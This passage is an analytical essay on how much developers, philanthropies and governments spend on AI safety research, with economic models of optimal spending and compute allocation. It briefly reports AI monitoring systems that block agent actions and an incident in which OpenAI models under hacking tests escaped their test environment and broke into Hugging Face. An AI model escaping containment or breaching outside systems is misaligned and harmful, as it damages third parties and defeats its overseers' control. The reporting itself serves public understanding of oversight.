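Another 20 percent figure, easily confused with the pledge, came out of OpenAI in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new system that monitors the company's riskiest AI work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. If the system covered 30 percent of the company's compute, it would add 6 percent to the total compute bill.

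Most of that cost is for using a safety method rather than finding one. A developer does research when it tests whether a monitor can catch a cheating model, and then pays a running cost every time it uses the monitor. Society may need more spending on both. But the argument that others can use research without paying for it applies much less to running costs, since one company's monitor doesn't watch another company's models.

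Anthropic has running costs of this kind too. 凤凰网 reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about 0.002 percent. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which people read roughly the 50 most serious. The 6 percent for safety research and OpenAI's 20 percent measure different things, because the 6 percent doesn't include safety classifiers. Comparing them directly would make OpenAI look more than three times as generous.

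OpenAI also gave up some capability research that summer. It stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. The pause followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. It also followed an August test, after which OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules.

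Pausing a training run can cost a developer a lot of money without producing any knowledge about risk. OpenAI's pause did produce some research, because the company used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards in the meantime. A careful account of its safety spending would include those tests, list the monitoring separately, and exclude revenue lost during the pause.

### What developers spend in dollars

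The compute and infrastructure expense in Anthropic's prospectus is not a research budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, when the company's revenue was $16.286 billion. Sacra, which analyses private companies, puts the same expense at $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.381 billion a year earlier. The expense covers serving customers as well as other uses of compute, and presumably excludes researchers' pay.

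The closest figure for OpenAI comes from leaked accounts. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the company spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, on revenue of about $4.3 billion. Unlike Anthropic's figure, this is a research total, but it is a year older. Neither figure separates out safety research.

Multiplying Anthropic's 6 percent by its compute bill would not give its safety budget. The 6 percent is a share of research compute in one week, while the bill covers a period of months and includes compute used to serve customers. Chips also vary in price. Sacra notes that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion of unusually expensive short-term compute. If safety researchers mostly used cheaper chips under long contracts, 6 percent of the compute would have cost much less than 6 percent of the money. The calculation would also leave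 out salaries, which may be a large part of what safety research costs.

Future compute commitments are an even worse guide to research spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion, but that money pays for chips the company will use in later years, and Anthropic may not yet know how it will divide them between serving customers and research.

### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that it spent about $46 million on the field in 2023. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* asked machine-learning researchers to study whether AI systems might pursue goals that no one gave them. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million on proposals over five months, and more if enough of them were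 good.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, is one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A company that suddenly needs independent experts cannot create them in a month, and Coefficient Giving had in effect paid in advance for a service that OpenAI turned out to want. The grant corrected a market failure if OpenAI would not otherwise have paid to keep such experts available, as the incentive to free ride suggests. If OpenAI would have paid, the grant saved the company money.

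More money would not immediately have produced more research. Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the funder's spending in that field. When the organisation tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Low spending can therefore result from a lack of staff or good proposals as well as a lack of money. But researchers have little reason to prepare proposals they don't expect anyone to fund, so the lack of ready projects could be a result of earlier low funding.

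Critics of the field have produced much larger totals. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The network she describes includes hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Little of the money spent on campaigning belongs in a total for risk research, because it doesn't fund studies of what harm AI may cause.

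The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put spending by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes these figures from the New York Post and calls the newspaper's presentation deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and a total of everything its donors have given would include both. The same newspaper article puts donations to political candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, and that sum still combines money for election campaigns with money for research.

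An estimate of $2.879 billion from October 2026 needs similar care. It combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections, so it doesn't measure how much has been spent on research. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to an intermediary, which passes $8 million to a laboratory and keeps the rest for later. The foundation also expects to give another $20 million in two years. Adding the three amounts gives $38 million, but the laboratory has received only $8 million.

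### Government money

Governments began to fund institutes for testing advanced AI in 2023. Britain started with £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American institute in the 2024 fiscal year. Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years. These starting budgets also covered work other than research, such as advising ministers and testing models before release.

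Public research grants have been similar in size. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced its first awards for research on safe AI systems, worth $10.9 million, under a $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. In 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI behave as intended. Its partners included the Canadian institute, charities, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

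Such partnerships make it hard to say who paid for what. Adding the full American programme to Open Philanthropy's grants would count the charity's contribution twice. The British fund includes support from a developer, so counting all of it as government money would overstate public spending. Some partners also contribute computing credits, which cost a cloud company less than their list price.

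These budgets also leave out research that universities pay for through ordinary salaries, which probably includes many of the safety papers by authors without links to specialised funders.

### From 1 to 16 to 1 to 22,000

People often say that the world spends one dollar on AI safety for every 100, or every 10,000, it spends on making AI more capable. Either ratio is easy to get from real figures. The table below also uses Stanford HAI's figure of $109 billion for private investment in American AI in 2024.

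| Amount for safety | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 | The other 94% | 1 to 16 |
| $1 billion from a few donors, over many years | US private AI investment, 2024 | 1 to 110 |
| $40 million call for proposals, five months in 2025 | OpenAI's research spending, first half of 2025 | 1 to 170 |
| The same $40 million | US private AI investment, 2024 | 1 to 2,700 |
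| $10 million for the US institute, fiscal year 2024 | US private AI investment, 2024 | 1 to 11,000 |
| $36 million grant to Redwood Research | Anthropic's future compute commitments | 1 to 22,000 |

The ratios of 1 to 110 and 1 to 11,000 both compare safety funding with the same single year of investment. The first counts several years of giving, including money for campaigns, which raises safety's apparent share. The second lowers it by counting only one agency and leaving out every charity, university and company. Investment is also a poor measure of spending on capability research, because it pays for sales staff and for companies that only sell products built on someone else's model, and a startup may keep some of it in the bank for years.

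Most ratios based on outside money also leave out what developers spend on safety themselves, which may be the largest part. Suppose developers spend $10 billion on research, including $500 million on safety, and charities and governments add $50 million for safety. If only the outside money is counted, the ratio of spending on safety research to spending on other research is 1 to 190. If the developers' safety research is included, the ratio is about 1 to 17. The first ratio measures only independent research, but it may still be relevant to someone who thinks companies will not study the most awkward risks or publish their findings.

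A fair comparison would cover the same year, countries and kinds of spending on both sides. Anthropic's compute figure comes closest because it divides up one company's research compute for one week, but it covers a single developer and is not in dollars. The rows about outside money show little more than that charities and governments have far smaller budgets than the developers.

Such ratios can also get worse while safety funding grows. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose more than fourfold in a year. If a charity had doubled its grants over the same period, its grants would still have fallen by more than half relative to those costs.

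### When the donors own AI shares

Philanthropy can correct a market failure because a donor who cares about society can fund any study worth more than it costs, even if nobody profits from it. This works less well if the donor's wealth depends on the companies being studied.

Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes. If 1 percent went to risk research, that would be $400 million a year, ten times the amount Open Philanthropy planned for its 2025 call. Sacra reports that Anthropic recorded about $2 billion of charges in the third quarter of 2026 for matching donations, though that figure doesn't show how much will go to research on AI.

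Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies that build it. Suppose a foundation owns $2 billion of a developer's shares and gives away 5 percent of its wealth each year. A researcher asks it for $1 million to look for a serious flaw in that developer's models. If the study finds one and the shares fall by 10 percent, the foundation loses $200 million, and its grants fall by $10 million a year. The foundation therefore shares the developer's financial reason to avoid bad news. Even if it has no interest in profit, it might hesitate to fund the study because it believes its other grants do a lot of good.

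There is also an argument for a donor worried about AI risk to hold AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the need for risk research will probably grow, and so will the value of the shares. A foundation whose holdings doubled could double its grants when they were most useful. But this fails if an accident drives the shares down, because the foundation would then have less money when people most wanted to know what had gone wrong.

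A stock market listing could create the conflict, but could also eventually weaken it by letting donors sell their shares. A foundation that sold its AI shares and diversified would have much less to lose from an unfavorable study. But donors who expect the shares to keep rising may not want to sell, and employees who have given away some of their shares may still hold the rest.

Some people who fund work on AI risk also invest in AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter post, describes the case of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on its rating method. The post acknowledges that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests that its ratings are not simply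 friendly. It objects to the arrangement itself, and points out that an early investor in a drug company would have to disclose a conflict of interest if they also funded the institute evaluating the company's drug.

Tallinn might also have invested in an AI developer because he worries about AI, so that he could influence the company and spend the profits on checking it. Without his money, SaferAI might have less funding or none. Disclosing the connection would at least let readers of SaferAI's ratings take it into account. To find out whether owning AI shares affects which studies donors fund, researchers would have to compare the proposals rejected by donors who own such shares with those rejected by other donors, but foundations seldom publish rejected proposals.

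## How much risk research would be enough?

To tell whether safety research is underfunded, we need to estimate how much harm additional spending would prevent. A low share of research spending doesn't show this by itself. If another $1 million of safety research would prevent $5 million of expected harm, a developer should spend more. If it would prevent only $200,000, the money would do more good elsewhere.

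Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to estimate the right amount of spending for the most extreme danger, that AI kills everyone.

### What a 1 percent risk of death is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones does not rely on the comparison, since there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves, whereas someone who pays for risk research protects everyone a little.

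The main calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Spread over 20 years, that would be $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

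That is the value of removing the whole risk, which money probably cannot do, so Jones adds assumptions about how well spending works. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Each sum equal to a year's GDP would halve the removable risk that remains. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

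The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP, per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
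| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend is lower if spending is less effective, because each dollar removes less risk. It is also lower if spending is much more effective, because society then needs less money to remove most of the risk.

### Do the benefits cover the cost?

These shares are inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life they are based on. In the baseline, each American would give up 15.8 percent of $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000. The risk would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

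The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, most easily seen in Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile. The test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of removing all of that risk (0.6 of a year's GDP, after allowing for people being ten years older by then). The result is 3, and anything above 1 is supposed to justify spending. But ten years of spending cost ten times as much as one. Spending a single year's GDP would buy a benefit worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 of a year's GDP.

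If costs and benefits are both counted in years, Jones's formulas justify no spending in the baseline, and justify some only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, they justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates therefore still have a case for large spending, but someone who puts the risk at 1 percent needs another reason, such as more effective spending or concern for future generations.

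Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The same mismatch probably inflates that average.

A simpler test doesn't require the model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so another $1 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about one in 8 million, but that figure comes from an assumption about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and nobody has spent close to that on AI risk. The first few billion could do much more per dollar if funders start with the most promising projects. Jones's total also includes spending on anything that lowers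 the risk, so research would be only part of it.

### Dividing a developer's compute

Safety research needs compute as well as money. Li Gan, whose model of racing developers came up earlier, asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* where a single developer should find more compute for safety research. Like the earlier model, the paper covers the period until AI surpasses human scientists, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Full speed means 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

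Capability research speeds up with more compute, but less than proportionally. Halving its share of compute slows progress to about 71 percent of full speed. Since the developer's total compute doubles every six months, this delays the end of the period by only about four months.

Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger. The danger in any month is (h + k × pace) × e^−S, where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower progress therefore means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives S more time to grow. Adding up the monthly dangers gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. Gan calculates that a danger of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability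 of about 11 percent.

A regulator chooses the shares that minimise this probability, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent (about two months' worth) of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

### Who should give up the compute?

When a developer takes chips from customers for safety research, they lose services immediately, whereas taking chips from capability research affects them later, because better models arrive later and the chips used to develop them take longer to become free. If customers could use all those freed chips at once, a month's delay would be a larger loss to them than giving up the extra safety compute now, so the developer should take it from them. If customers could not use all the chips at once, the developer should slow capability research as well.

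In the baseline, if customers can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute at the end of the period, taking compute from them removes more danger for the same loss of services than taking it from capability research. Below that share, the reverse is true. Gan finds that taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger if they can use 95 percent, while taking it from capability research removes about a third more if customers can use only 45 percent.

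Suppose all the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, so that no capability is delayed. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the period would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the same loss to customers at the start would cut it to 51 percent. If the initial probability were 25 percent, the concentrated plan would cut it to 14 percent. Under that plan, safety would start with more than a third of all compute and return to 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. Spending early is more effective because the knowledge gained lowers risk at every later stage, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and chips scarcer.

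Larger sacrifices buy less and less, especially if only customers make them:

| Services customers lose | Catastrophe, if only customers give up compute | Catastrophe, if capability research may give up compute too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 50–51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28–34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 15–21% |

The ranges depend on how much compute customers can use at the end. Gan does not say which row is best, because the model does not assign a value to the harm from a catastrophe. It shows how to get the most safety from a given sacrifice, but how much to sacrifice is still a matter of judgment.

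### What Gan assumes

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on Gan's assumptions, many of which come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It gave the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example", along with a guess that careful regulation could lower the probability to 40 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would produce that 40 percent. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works well.

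Gan also assumed the starting shares and a tenfold increase in research speed as models improve. As in the race model, Gan assumed that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Gan further assumed that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. If the danger continues after that, fixed shares that cost customers the same 11.5 percent leave the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

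Whether the extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customer service is also uncertain. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the extra should come from research, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts suggest that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research. But the other 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, a rate that Gan assumed rather than measured.

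### Proposals for fixed shares

Several groups have proposed a share of resources for risk research without calculating the optimal share. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for spending at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2026, after employees of leading developers asked for ways to "pace" AI, proposals shifted from budgets to compute. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending any particular mechanism.

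Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of compute that developers use for capability research. The table shows their illustration of a developer before and after such a limit, alongside the minimum shares suggested by the AI Futures Project, which published both proposals.

| Use of compute | Dean and Larsen, before | Dean and Larsen, after | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 19% | 51% | 70% |
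| Capability research | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% | not specified |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | not specified |

A limit on capability research does not guarantee more safety research, because a developer could use all the freed compute to serve customers. Dean and Larsen mainly want to gain time. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They expect this to be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

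The 25 percent minimum would direct compute straight to safety research, but somebody would have to decide which research counts. The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results and most of the code. A developer that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with every rival. But developers might keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the research less useful. The group suggests starting at 5 percent and raising the minimum if the results look good.

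It also acknowledges that fixed shares have the weakness of gaining most of their extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. Gan's result instead favors early research, because knowledge gained early is useful for longer. In Gan's baseline, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period to justify a growing share relative to customers. Nobody knows whether better AI will make it that much more productive.

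*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, would require 25 percent of compute to go to safety once models score 205 on an index of AI capabilities. The strongest public model scored 169 in late October 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the index, found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so 205 would be about two and a half years away if that pace held. The 25 percent figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes into safety. That is weak support for a research target, because that money mostly buys safety equipment that engineers already know how to build.

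In December 2026, California legislators introduced a bill that would limit the share of compute used for advanced AI research, but they left the percentage blank. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the limit would start in April 2027, and a state agency could later set a minimum for safety compute.

### How to audit capability research

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to check that the developer is using the compute the auditor can see as it says, and that it is not using other compute the auditor cannot see. The second check matters even for rules that do not mention compute, because a company could use hidden chips to break almost any rule.

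The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would also record the code and data behind each job, and AI systems and people would use the logs to classify the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. About every two weeks, the developer would publish its totals and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that weren't counted as capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen.

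Random checks catch large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other work were really capability research, and auditors could recognise it, 30 checks would miss it only about 4 percent of the time. If only a hundredth were, they would miss it 74 percent of the time.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows AI when companies relabel their work to get around it. Counting everything a developer does as capability research would meet both requirements, but it would also prevent developers from doing safety research or serving customers. Companies could exploit any narrower definition.

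Developers do not yet keep suitable records. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than by job, and the company's 6 percent estimate for safety relied on rough labels. The California bill would not require independent checks of reported compute until October 2028, 18 months after its limit would take effect. Lifland and colleagues also warn that the bill exempts research on models trained with less than a set amount of compute, so developers could move their research to smaller models.

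Other proposals would regulate models or risks instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text. Developers would cross each limit only after they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures. But he noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code or solve science problems.

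Another option is to make a developer stop until outside auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to argue this convincingly for a dangerously capable model. Auditors might also approve weak arguments under commercial pressure. Fixed shares are cruder, but auditors can check them by counting chip hours.

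### Could the field use more money?

There may not be enough good projects to spend extra money on, as some grantmakers have already found. Suppose a field has 20 good projects that cost $5 million each, and funders offer $300 million. The first $100 million does a lot of good, while the rest pays for weaker projects or goes unspent.

This is a good argument against raising spending overnight. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 20 times what OpenAI was spending on all its research in 2025. But the argument does not show that the field already has enough money, because funders could use some of the extra $200 million to train people who will have good projects in a few years. The best budget may therefore start low and rise steadily.

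Compute also has diminishing returns. Under the same assumptions Gan used for the race, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent makes knowledge grow only about a fifth faster, though that can still be worthwhile when the danger is large.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Some safety work also makes models more capable, as training on human ratings did. The AI Futures Project assumes that 25 units of compute spent on safety research would advance capabilities as much as 5 units spent on capability research. At that ratio, moving 5 units from serving customers to safety research would speed up AI as much as one extra unit of capability research. Moving 5 units from capability research to safety research would still slow AI down, because capability research would lose 5 units and get back the equivalent of only one. The objection that safety research speeds up AI is therefore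 strongest when the research uses compute taken from customers or money from outside donors.

Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, to see how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares without knowing which was true. When safety research had no effect on capabilities, the loss was at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe probability. When it affected capabilities, the loss could reach 5.9 points in one baseline case, because a regulator who knew about the effect could have chosen more safety research within the same limits. In that case, finding out whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce the largest possible loss. Studies of how safety research affects capabilities could therefore be unusually useful to whoever sets the shares.

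### The cost of delay

Slower AI could mean slower growth and later cures for diseases. The think tank IFP therefore wants to move resources away from automated AI research only if that research passes a threshold of severe risk. The resources would then go to wider use of existing AI or to making further automation safer. In the earlier *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones found that if AI lowers mortality, people might reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it.

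More risk research need not delay AI, though. Jones's spending model takes the arrival of AI as given, and in Gan's main result, customers give up some service but every capability still arrives on time. The objection applies to limits on capability research, and its strength depends on the size of the risk.

About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then result in the deaths of 0.3 percent of the population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. Someone who accepts Gan's 75 percent, and expects a loss of control to be fatal, could easily believe that a year would achieve this. In Jones's baseline, even unlimited spending lowers the risk by only 0.5 percentage points, so a year's delay would have to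 achieve more than half as much to be worthwhile.
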